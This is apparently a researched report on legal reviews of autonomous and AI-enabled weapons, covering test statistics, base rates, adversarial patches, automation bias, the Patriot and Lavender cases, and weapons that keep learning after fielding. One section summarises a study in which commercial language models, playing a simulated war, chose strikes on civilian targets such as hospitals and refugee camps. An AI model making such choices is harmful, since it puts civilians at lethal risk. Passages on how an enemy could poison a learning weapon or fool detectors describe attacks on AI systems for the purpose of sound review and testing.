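The software would need separate trials in a town, because tanks there stand in shadow or half under a roof. Suppose it recognises them just as well. One tank is in an empty factory yard, and another is against a block of flats with forty families in the cellar. Both are military objectives, but an attack on the second would very probably be disproportionate. The officer cannot make one judgment that covers both, and the camera cannot show who is in the cellar. A shorter search doesn't help much, because the families are already there.

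The Protocol also forbids area bombardment, in which attackers treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A reviewer could argue that an order to hit any tank in the town does much the same, but a single small warhead aimed at a single tank may not count as a bombardment.

The officer could judge each tank if she saw it on her screen first. But if the munition attacked unless she called it off, she couldn't stop a strike when the enemy jammed the link. The reviewers therefore require that, in the town, the munition attack only after she has confirmed the particular tank. If the signal fails, it does nothing. Under this rule the munition is no longer an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and the army has to accept that an enemy with a good jammer can stop it altogether.

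The reviewers refuse the autonomous mode for the town and approve the mode in which the officer confirms each target. They might still allow autonomous use against a walled barracks on the outskirts if the army has watched it long enough to know that no civilians are inside, because the barracks would then be legally similar to the desert. They therefore base the main condition on what the officer can know before launch, and keep the figures for area and duration as upper limits.

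These decisions rest mainly on existing rules, so even a reviewer who thinks human control must become law before reviewers can require it could make them. A reviewer who cares only about results would agree for now, but might reconsider if trials showed that the autonomous mode harmed fewer civilians in towns than officers using screens did.

### What the questions cannot settle

**Proportionality.** The reviewers dealt with proportionality in the desert by keeping the munition away from civilians, and in the town by giving each decision back to the officer. Suppose the manufacturer offers software that counts the people near a tank and calls off the attack if there are more than three. Reviewers could test whether the count is accurate, but not whether three is the right limit. Stopping a tank that is about to fire on a field hospital may justify more risk to civilians than destroying one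 that has run out of fuel, and a tank's importance can change while the munition is in the air. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into such systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible.

Even if only results matter, the reviewer has no correct answer against which to score the software's judgments of proportionality. Officers may well judge proportionality badly too, especially under fire, but that doesn't give her one. She could compare the software's choices with those of a panel of experienced officers, but this would show only how often they agree, and the officers might also disagree among themselves.

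The law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Reviewers can run trials in which soldiers raise their hands or wave a white cloth, but people surrender in many other ways, and a wounded man lying still may look much like a sniper. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, sceptics doubt that anyone can find measurable signs that reliably distinguish these people from fighters. The problem is fairly small for a munition that targets tanks, but it comes up in every attack by one that targets people. A low error rate in trials would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in situations that nobody thought to stage.

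A cautious reviewer could limit her approval of such a weapon to places where surrender is practically impossible, but it is hard to think of a place where soldiers fight and nobody could surrender or be wounded. She could also require a person to confirm each target. If neither condition is workable, she has good grounds to refuse the weapon under existing law.

Some people object on grounds of dignity to a machine killing a person, even if the target is lawful and the machine never makes a mistake. Human Rights Watch bases this objection on the Martens clause, the 1899 formula about humanity and public conscience. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac summarise its argument that humanity requires the capacity for compassion, which machines lack. Critics answer that a weapon without emotions may attack more precisely and so treat people more humanely. They also ask whose conscience counts as public,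 since opinion surveys have had mixed results.

Some states rely instead on the target's rights to life and dignity under human rights law, whose role in war is disputed.

Better test results would not answer the objection, so a reviewer has no evidence to request. If her government treats the Martens clause as a separate test, she could refuse the weapon under it, though she would have little precedent. Otherwise she can only report the objection to the minister. States could also adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A reviewer would then only have to establish what the weapon is designed to hit and how the army plans to use it.

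## What tests before fielding can show about the machine and its operator

The reviewers who approved the loitering munition for use over the desert relied on trials of its software, because reviewers cannot tell from a learned model's parameters what the munition will attack. Goussac and Liivoja write in their Lieber Institute post that this opacity also complicates testing. If the army counts on the officer to catch the machine's mistakes, the trials have to test her too.

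### What a clean record proves

Suppose the farmland drone met a civilian vehicle in each of the manufacturer's 300 trials and never attacked. A drone that attacks one civilian vehicle in a hundred has a 99 per cent chance of passing a single trial, so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the drone attacks fewer than about one civilian vehicle in a hundred.

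By the statistical "rule of three", if *n* trials produce no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial ends in a wrong attack, the manufacturer would need 473 trials instead of about 300 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

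A drone that meets the limit may still fail the test. One that attacks a civilian vehicle once in 2,000 encounters has half the error rate that the 0.1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without such an attack.

Few armies would pay for 3,000 live trials of a munition that destroys itself when it attacks. Testers can instead fly its camera on an ordinary aircraft, run its software on recorded images or simulate the whole flight. But Assaad and Dorsey think that collecting data on every aspect of a battlefield is almost impossible, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one. Testers therefore tend to get most of their trials from the least realistic tests.

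The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were ten passes over each of thirty vehicles, and the drone always reacted to the same vehicle in the same way, the manufacturer would effectively have thirty trials, and the upper limit would rise to nearly 10 per cent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video would be even weaker evidence.

Reviewers should also ask about trials that the manufacturer left out. If it ran twenty batches of 300 trials with a drone whose true error rate was 1 per cent, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one batch without errors, and it could then present that batch alone. A similar problem arises if engineers correct the model after each failure and rerun the same test, because the model may end up fitted to the test.

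Finally, the reviewers need the error rate per flight, since the officer decides whether to launch each flight. If the drone has an error rate of 0.1 per cent per vehicle and passes 200 civilian vehicles in a six-hour search, it has an 18 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them on each flight, assuming its errors are independent.

### When most vehicles are civilian

Test sets often contain about as many tanks as civilian vehicles, but farmland rarely does. Suppose the software finds 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks. The following table keeps these rates fixed and changes only the mix of vehicles.

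| Place | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Farmland | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Farmland after the army has destroyed eight tanks | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| Desert | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

Over the farmland, each of the drone's flags is as likely to be wrong as right, although the software works exactly as well as it did in the test. Statisticians call this the effect of base rates, meaning how common each kind of object is. The share of wrong flags grows as the army destroys tanks, because fewer tanks remain among the same number of tractors and cars.

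For 99 per cent of flags on the farmland to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. By the rule of three, proving this would take about 30,000 trials without a false flag. Restricting the drone to the desert achieves nearly the same result without changing the software, though the reviewers would still need trials there. Conditions on the place of use are therefore very useful, provided that someone has counted the civilian vehicles.

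Engineers can also raise the threshold score at which the software flags a vehicle. If the software then wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of other vehicles but found only 80 per cent of tanks, eight out of nine flags on the farmland would be correct. But the army would miss more tanks, so it has a reason to prefer a lower threshold than its lawyers might choose.

The 1 per cent is an average across all types of civilian vehicle. Suppose one civilian vehicle in fifty in the test set is a tracked excavator, and the software flags half of the excavators and no other civilian vehicle. The overall rate is 1 per cent, but at a quarry the drone might attack half the excavators. Reviewers should ask for the results by vehicle type as well as the total.

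### Unfamiliar places and an enemy who cheats

All of these figures assume that the trials resemble the drone's actual use. Distribution shift, a common problem in software that recognises vehicles from the air, undermines this assumption. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, examined detectors trained in one region and used in another. The detectors did worse in the new region because roads, building layouts, types of vehicle, light and camera angle all differ between regions. The researchers collected pictures from New Zealand and Utah and generated artificial training pictures that imitated the new region. This improved the usual accuracy score by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy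 the detectors had lost in the move.

The remedy requires real pictures from the new region, each labeled to show whether it contains a vehicle. An army can easily photograph its own farmland, but it may not be able to photograph the enemy's until the war has begun.

A bigger change in the pictures can reduce performance further. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a research survey, reports that one standard detector performed 50 per cent worse on aerial pictures than on pictures taken from the ground, and another performed 30 per cent worse. This is an extreme case, because a competent manufacturer would train a drone on aerial pictures.

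Infrared cameras depend less on daylight, but they don't remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences within and between the collections of infrared pictures taken from drones that researchers use. Developers also tend to test in good weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) criticizes the testing of drone-detection cameras, most of which have been tested only in clear weather although they will have to work in fog.

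A single test under familiar conditions can even make the wrong product look best. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs for detecting small landmines on the ground in pictures from drones and ground robots. The programs ranked differently on pictures that resembled their training pictures than on pictures from unfamiliar conditions, and larger models did not consistently handle the change better. An army that buys the drone with the highest score on the manufacturer's own test may therefore get one that works less well on its farmland than a lower-scoring drone would.

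Reviewers can ask the manufacturer to keep all pictures from several regions out of training and then test the system on each of those regions separately. They should look at the worst result as well as the average, because the next region where the system is used may resemble the worst one. Even so, they learn only about the kinds of difference that somebody thought to include in the tests.

Unlike fog or new terrain, an enemy deliberately looks for ways to make the drone fail. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, placed printed patterns on and around cars to confuse a detector that viewed them from above. In outdoor trials, a pattern on the roof cut the detector's confidence score for vehicles to between a fifth and about a third of its usual level. The detector was an older one, and the researchers knew fully how it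 worked, which an enemy rarely would unless it had captured a drone or stolen the software.

The placement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors. Simulations therefore do not reliably predict which tricks will work in the field, and testers should try some of them with real objects.

If an enemy hides a tank from the drone, the army loses a lawful target, which is mainly a military problem. A drone that mistakes something civilian for a tank is a more serious problem for a legal review. An enemy might also park a dummy tank beside a clinic to provoke a strike that kills patients. Placing it there would probably be unlawful, but the attacker would still have a duty to spare the patients.

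The rule of three cannot put a limit on such errors, because it assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials. An army can instead appoint a team to play the enemy and give it time to look for weaknesses. Conn and colleagues want testers to check whether a system that recognises people copes with disguise, camouflage and decoys, and the same check applies to a system that recognises tanks. If the team finds a trick that works, the reviewers know of a definite weakness, but finding none may mean either that the drone is robust or that the team was short of time or ideas.

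Conn and colleagues also want testers to examine how a system's functions affect one another, because an error in one can spread to the rest. The drone's recognition software and its electronic boundary might each pass a separate test, but if jamming pushed the drone across the boundary, it would apply its tank recognition to a village full of tractors.

### Language models that propose strikes

Armies are also trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft plans and suggest actions to commanders. Planning problems seldom have a single right answer, so testers can't score a model by counting correct answers, but they can count the plainly unlawful actions it suggests.

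In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three commercial models in a simulated air war. Each model played all six fictional countries for fourteen turns. In every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of thirty, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge, a port or a power station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran thirty simulations per model, ten each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

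| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which can be lawful. The region had little effect on civilian strikes.

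Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths expected from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on three similar attacks from the past ten years. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He treats these figures as useful only for comparison, because actual deaths depend on factors such as the time of day. Even so, testing a model one decision at a time would have missed the rise, so a test should last as long as the planned use.

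Half of the thirty actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack, as Drinkall acknowledges. He had no human players for comparison, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better in the same game. The models were the ordinary commercial versions, and all three are now old.

The rate of civilian strikes also depends on whether it is counted per action or per simulation. Six countries with three actions in each of fourteen turns can take 252 actions per simulation, so LLaMA chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of its possible actions. Yet two-thirds of its simulations contained at least one such strike. Thirty simulations per model is also a small sample. By the rule of three, a model that attacked no civilian targets in thirty runs could still do so in nearly one run in ten.

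The most useful result for a reviewer is that models in the same role behaved differently. Test results for one model are weak evidence about another, so the army should test the model it plans to use, with the instructions and list of options that its staff will give it.

### Officers who trust the machine too much or too little

If half of the drone's flags over the farmland are wrong, the army could have an officer check each one. This helps only if she can recognise the wrong ones and is willing to reject them.

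Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to an error of commission, as when an officer approves a strike on an excavator because the software has labelled it a tank. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when she fails to notice an ambulance because the software gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice in favour of one's own judgment.

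Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to judge from a few features of an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

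In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser to them as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. On an index combining knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity, the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after the AI's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. People who were less skilled at the task also followed the advice more often. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

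But changing one's mind is not always a mistake, and the participants were poor at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what influences people to follow a machine, but weaker evidence of how often a trained officer would follow it into an error.

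In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check it.

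The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. A reviewer should use the higher pair, because it estimates how often the person checking the advice follows it when it is wrong.

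Both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent, so the cadets were less gullible but practically no better at using good advice. Their training may have made them less gullible, but this cannot be proved from the study because the cadets had volunteered, they scored 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, and the public had three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys.

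An operator who rejects good advice not to shoot can kill people. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. That is reasonable up to a point, but the advice was right or wrong at random under either description, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. An officer who hears that a system has passed its legal review may likewise trust it more, even in situations the review did not cover.

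Better software may also make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After checking many correct suggestions, a person has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

None of the participants in these experiments was tired or under fire, and the cadets had not yet served as officers. The design also could not measure errors of omission, because everyone had to answer before seeing any advice. The percentages therefore do not show how a particular targeting staff will perform.

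### The Patriot and Lavender

Both the machine and its operators failed in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking failed, as did the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error by the automated aid started a chain of human and technical failures, and the established practice of relying on the automatic settings contributed to it.

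The operators' organisation had taught them to leave the decision largely to the system, so they were not simply gullible. A test of individual soldiers might not have exposed this. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about cases where staff are ordered to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the orders.

The problem may have been worse because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq. Even a small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile would then have made a large share of the alarms false. A test with equal numbers of each would not have shown this.

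Much less is certain about Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, summarises both sides. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024 that the army relied on AI-generated target lists on a large scale. Staff allegedly approved each target in about twenty seconds, far too quickly for normal verification.

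The Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said such systems "are designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and rejected the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact". Citing the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim in early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

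If the allegations are true, officers approved the machine's suggestions and hardly checked them. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders decided how much error to accept, and automation bias is the wrong explanation for any wrongful deaths. Abraham's sources are anonymous and the army is defending its own conduct, so the public cannot settle the dispute.

An independent reviewer with access to the records could probably settle much of this. The system's logs might show how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected. Analysts who had not seen Lavender's ratings could examine a random sample of the people it marked. The article on The Cove concludes that the Israeli army has not documented its procedures well enough to withstand an independent review, even if they were adequate.

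### What a reviewer may infer

Reviewers learn more from test failures than from successes. If the drone dives on an excavator in a single properly conducted trial, they know that this can happen and can ask what caused it. If it never does, they know only that the error is probably rare for this version of the software in places like the test sites.

Reviewers can still use these limited results. Suppose 3,000 independent trials on farmland in summer, all without error, support an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle. If a short flight over a small area passes at most five such vehicles, the chance of a wrong attack is at most about 0.5 per cent per flight. The reviewers can then ask whether the army could accept that risk, given the value of the target and what else it could do to avoid a wrong attack. They can approve short summer flights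 over small areas and exclude winter flights until somebody has tested the machine in winter.

Ninety-five per cent confidence is a convention among statisticians, and reviewers should not treat it as a legal standard. They might reasonably want higher confidence for a weapon that will fly thousands of times. A low error rate also does not make each strike lawful, since the vehicle trials did not measure harm to people standing near a real tank.

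The reviewers can infer less about the officer. The experiments show that people accept wrong suggestions they could have checked and also reject many right ones. So reviewers should not count human approval of every target as a safeguard without evidence of how well the officer does it. The West Point results give some hope that training helps, but an army still has to test its own officers on its own system.

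### Testing the officer and the machine together

In the farmland example, with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the software flags an average of 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. If the officer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones, about 8.6 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles remain, and 19 per cent of the approved strikes are wrong. If she rejects only half of the wrong flags, that share is 37 per cent. Her check is useful in both cases, but the army needs to know what share of the wrong flags she catches.

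Testing the officer and the software separately won't show how many of the software's errors she will catch. She works from much the same picture as the software, and she may also mistake an excavator under a net for a tank. If she tends to make the same mistakes, she will catch fewer of its errors than her score on ordinary pictures suggests. A second source of information, such as a radio report from troops nearby, might help her more than a sharper image from the same camera.

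A joint trial would have real officers use the real software, with the targets per hour, staffing and shift length that the army plans for war. The staffing matters because armies use such software partly to reduce the number of people they need. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system and twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Testers would learn little about such a unit from a trial with more staff than it would have in war.

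Testers should slip in proposals they know to be wrong and record how many officers reject and how long they take to decide. They should also include correct warnings, such as a message that a vehicle is an ambulance, to find out whether officers ignore them. Some officers should do the same task without the software. Otherwise reviewers cannot tell whether it reduces wrongful strikes or adds to them.

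These trials need to be long. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong. To see how officers handle 300 wrong ones, testers need 30,000 proposals. At eighty an hour, that takes 375 hours, or about a working week for each of ten officers. If the officers let roughly 8 per cent of the wrong proposals through, the trial would estimate the true rate to within about three percentage points. The margin would be wider if one or two officers made most of the errors.

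Officers who see many mistakes in a test will probably become more watchful than they would be in service, so making every fifth proposal wrong would save testers time but overstate how well officers catch errors. A sensible compromise might be a short trial with many errors, to find out which ones officers cannot recognise at all, followed by a longer trial with a realistic error rate.

If the drone attacks without anyone's approval, the officer's work comes before launch and needs a different test. Testers could give her a hundred planned missions, twenty of which break one of the reviewers' conditions in ways that are easy to miss, such as a boundary that includes a village or a forecast of fog. They would count how many of those twenty she launches. This would also show the reviewers whether their conditions are clear enough for an officer in a hurry to apply.

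Testing the machine and its operator together takes testers and officers away from other work, and the Pentagon cut the staff of its main test office in 2025. An army that cannot run such a trial may still have good reasons to keep a person in the process, for example to make somebody accountable for each strike. But without the trial, its reviewers should not assume that this person catches any particular share of the machine's errors.

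## How a military AI system changes after fielding

Suppose reviewers approve the farmland drone in January based on its test results. The drone that officers launch in June may no longer match those results, for any of five reasons.

| Route | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker updates the software | Code or settings, such as the score at which the drone attacks | The airframe, the warhead and every function the update leaves alone | Trials of the changed function and of any function that depends on it |
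| Engineers retrain the model on battlefield data | The parameters, possibly all of them | Usually the model's design and its list of target types | All error rates for recognition, even for vehicles missing from the new data |
| The weapon learns in use | The parameters, slightly with each observation and differently in each drone | The learning rule and the starting point | All error rates for recognition, increasingly with time |
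| The surroundings of a frozen model change | Terrain, weather, traffic or the enemy's camouflage | All the code and all the parameters | Error rates measured in the old conditions |
| The army finds a new use for the system or connects it to another | The task, the aircraft, the warhead, or who receives the output | The model's answer to any given picture | Evidence about the expected use, including the officer's part in it |

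### Updates and retraining

A software update may change only a single number. If customers complain about missed tanks and the maker lowers the drone's threshold score, the share of correct flags over the farmland could fall from eight in nine to about half. The engine and warhead trials would still be valid, but the recognition results the reviewers relied on would not. A barrister at Pump Court Chambers in England writes that an update affecting how a system selects or engages targets can make the system legally new.

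Military AI systems are usually retrained in response to what the enemy does. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers would then collect and label pictures of tanks with tyres, and resume training from the existing parameters.

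A model retrained to find tanks covered with tyres may become less accurate on other images, because training can shift every parameter. It may also have learned to associate tyres with tanks, and so mistake silage heaps for tanks, since farmers often use old tyres to weigh down the sheets over them. Because retraining produces a finished version, testers can check it for such errors before anyone installs it. But they may have only an afternoon, which is enough time to run the model on recorded pictures, most of which will predate the tyres, but not to hold many live trials.

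The new training data may also be poor. Developers and drone makers told Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that battlefield data vary greatly in quality, and one of them said labelling and cleaning the data was the most expensive and time-consuming part. A tired labeller who mistakes a dummy tank for a real one will pass that error on to the model.

### Changes that leave the software alone

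A model can become less reliable after fielding even if its parameters are frozen. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, developers warn that the guidance software now in service reacts differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. The enemy also changes its equipment. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reports that Russian drones appear with new modifications every week, such as satellite terminals and extra cameras. Software that recognises drones by their outline may have to handle these additions. The drone's flags also become less reliable as the army destroys tanks, because fewer remain to be found.

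An army can also move the software to another weapon. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes targeting modules for drones, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that the software is "easily transferable" from small drones to fixed-wing aircraft and even missiles. Test results from one weapon don't easily carry over to another, even if the code does. If a small drone films a tank from 100 metres and an aircraft films it from 1,000 metres with the same camera, the tank covers only about a hundredth as many pixels in the aircraft's picture. A missile also carries a larger warhead than a small drone, so a mistake near a house would probably kill more people.

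Such transfers are part of how Ukraine's industry works. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes modules that consist of a small chip with software and sometimes a camera. Builders can fit them to small drones, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground vehicles. If reviewers approve a module on one of these and builders then fit it to another, the earlier review covers only part of the new weapon.

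Connecting two systems can matter as much as moving one. Hunder reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that a senior Ukrainian official expects AI systems to join unified networks that speed up decisions. According to CSIS, the military increasingly requires drones and reconnaissance systems to feed a shared picture of the battlefield. Suppose reviewers approved the drone's software for reconnaissance because an officer would check each flag. Later, the flags appear automatically on a map that an artillery unit also uses, where they look the same as reports from soldiers who saw a tank. The unit may then fire at an excavator that the software mistook for a tank and nobody checked, although neither system has changed.

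### How learning in use works

After each observation, a weapon with in-situ learning adjusts its parameters by a rule such as this one:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

- θₜ is the list of all the model's parameters after *t* observations, so θ₀ is the model that the reviewers approved.
- xₜ is the new observation, for example a picture of a vehicle.
- yₜ is the answer that the system treats as correct, such as "tank".
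- L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from yₜ.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The minus sign makes each parameter move the other way, so that the loss falls.
- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

After *n* observations, the parameters are:

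θₙ = θ₀ − η [∇L(θ₀; x₀, y₀) + ∇L(θ₁; x₁, y₁) + … + ∇L(θₙ₋₁; xₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁)]

The reviewers know the weapon's initial parameters, θ₀, and its learning rate, η. Its later parameters depend on observations that nobody has yet made, and on their order, because the weapon calculates each gradient from the parameters that the previous step produced. Two identical drones that fly over different valleys will therefore end up with different models.

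An invented model with just three parameters shows what can go wrong. It checks whether a vehicle has tracks and whether it has a visible turret, and calculates

z = b + w₁ × tracks + w₂ × turret

where "tracks" and "turret" are 1 if present and 0 if not. The score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the drone attacks if it exceeds 0.5. The reviewers approved the model with b = −4, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6. A tank has both features, so it scores 0.95. An excavator has tracks but no turret, and scores 0.05.

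The enemy starts hiding its turrets under nets. Troops on the ground confirm that the vehicles are tanks, and the drone learns from each one with a learning rate of η = 0.1. With the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, each observation raises both w₁ and b by 0.1 × (1 − score). After twenty such tanks, any tracked vehicle without a visible turret scores 0.51, so the drone attacks excavators as well as tanks under nets.

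Every label in this example was correct. The score for a tank without a net has risen above 0.99, so an officer who counted only the tanks the drone found would think it had improved.

Machine-learning researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The rule reduces the error on the current picture but doesn't protect the model's answers about objects that no longer appear. A real model has many more features and might be able to distinguish a tank under a net from an excavator in another way. But each of its parameters affects its answers about many kinds of object, so training on new pictures can still make its answers about earlier objects worse.

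In war there will often be nobody to confirm what a vehicle was. The drone could use its own classification as the training label, but then it would reinforce its mistakes. An excavator that scored 0.55 for "tank" would be labeled a tank, and the next excavator would score higher.

The enemy can also choose what the drone sees. If the drone learns from its own answers, the enemy can add a little camouflage to its tanks each day, keeping them just below the threshold, and the drone will learn to ignore them. If it learns from confirmed strikes, dummy tanks built on tractors could teach it to attack tractors. Buchan warns that attackers might hack an AI system and reprogram it to attack civilians, but if a weapon learns in use, the enemy may be able to do similar damage without hacking it.

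### Whether a learning weapon can pass a review

Weapons that keep learning after fielding are hard to predict, so the ICRC and other critics doubt that they can pass a legal review. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that some can.

Under a plain reading of Article 36, reviewers would have to foresee, before a weapon is fielded, all the legally significant behaviour it might learn. They would need to anticipate what the weapon will encounter and how its software will respond, which may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many lawyers therefore propose further reviews at intervals after fielding.

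According to the article, this proposal also has a problem. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, but if reviewers examine in March what a weapon learned in February, the weapon may already have acted on it. The proposed solution is for each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers are sufficiently certain that it will stay within those limits, the series of reviews as a whole satisfies Article 36. In practice, this requires somebody to restrict how much the weapon can learn.

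The article also distinguishes optimisation from modification. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving target still locates and shoots targets, only more efficiently. Optimisation of this kind needs no new review as long as it does not make unlawful behaviour more likely. Learning that creates a new kind of risk to civilians, or increases an existing one, needs a new review. Engineers might prevent such learning, for example by stopping a weapon from learning to attack closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed, even if attacking closer would destroy more targets.

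This argument is sound but limited, because an unchanged goal offers little reassurance. The three-parameter drone kept the same goal of attacking tanks and still came to attack excavators. The argument therefore depends on the restriction on risk, which only works if it lies outside the part of the software that learns. A rule against attacking near civilians fails if the drone gradually loses its ability to recognise them, whereas a fixed boundary or a maximum flight time doesn't depend on what the drone has learned to recognise.

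Reviewers must also be able to work out how much learning could change the system. This is easy for the three-parameter drone. If it may learn from only five pictures between reviews, even the worst five would raise an excavator's score only to 0.11. For a model with millions of parameters, usually nobody can do this calculation. Limiting how far each parameter may move is only a partial safeguard, because tiny shifts in many parameters can together change the answer.

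The article quotes the lawyer William Boothby, who would accept a weapon that learns to recognise civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits derived from targeting law. This rule is sensible when the two functions are separate. In a single model, one update can both improve recognition and loosen those limits, as when the drone learned to recognise hidden tanks and lost what it had learned about excavators.

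According to the article, reviewers might have to examine every unit separately because each learns from its own experience. After a week, two hundred drones could be running two hundred different models. Showing that one model has an error rate below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials, so testing all two hundred would take 600,000.

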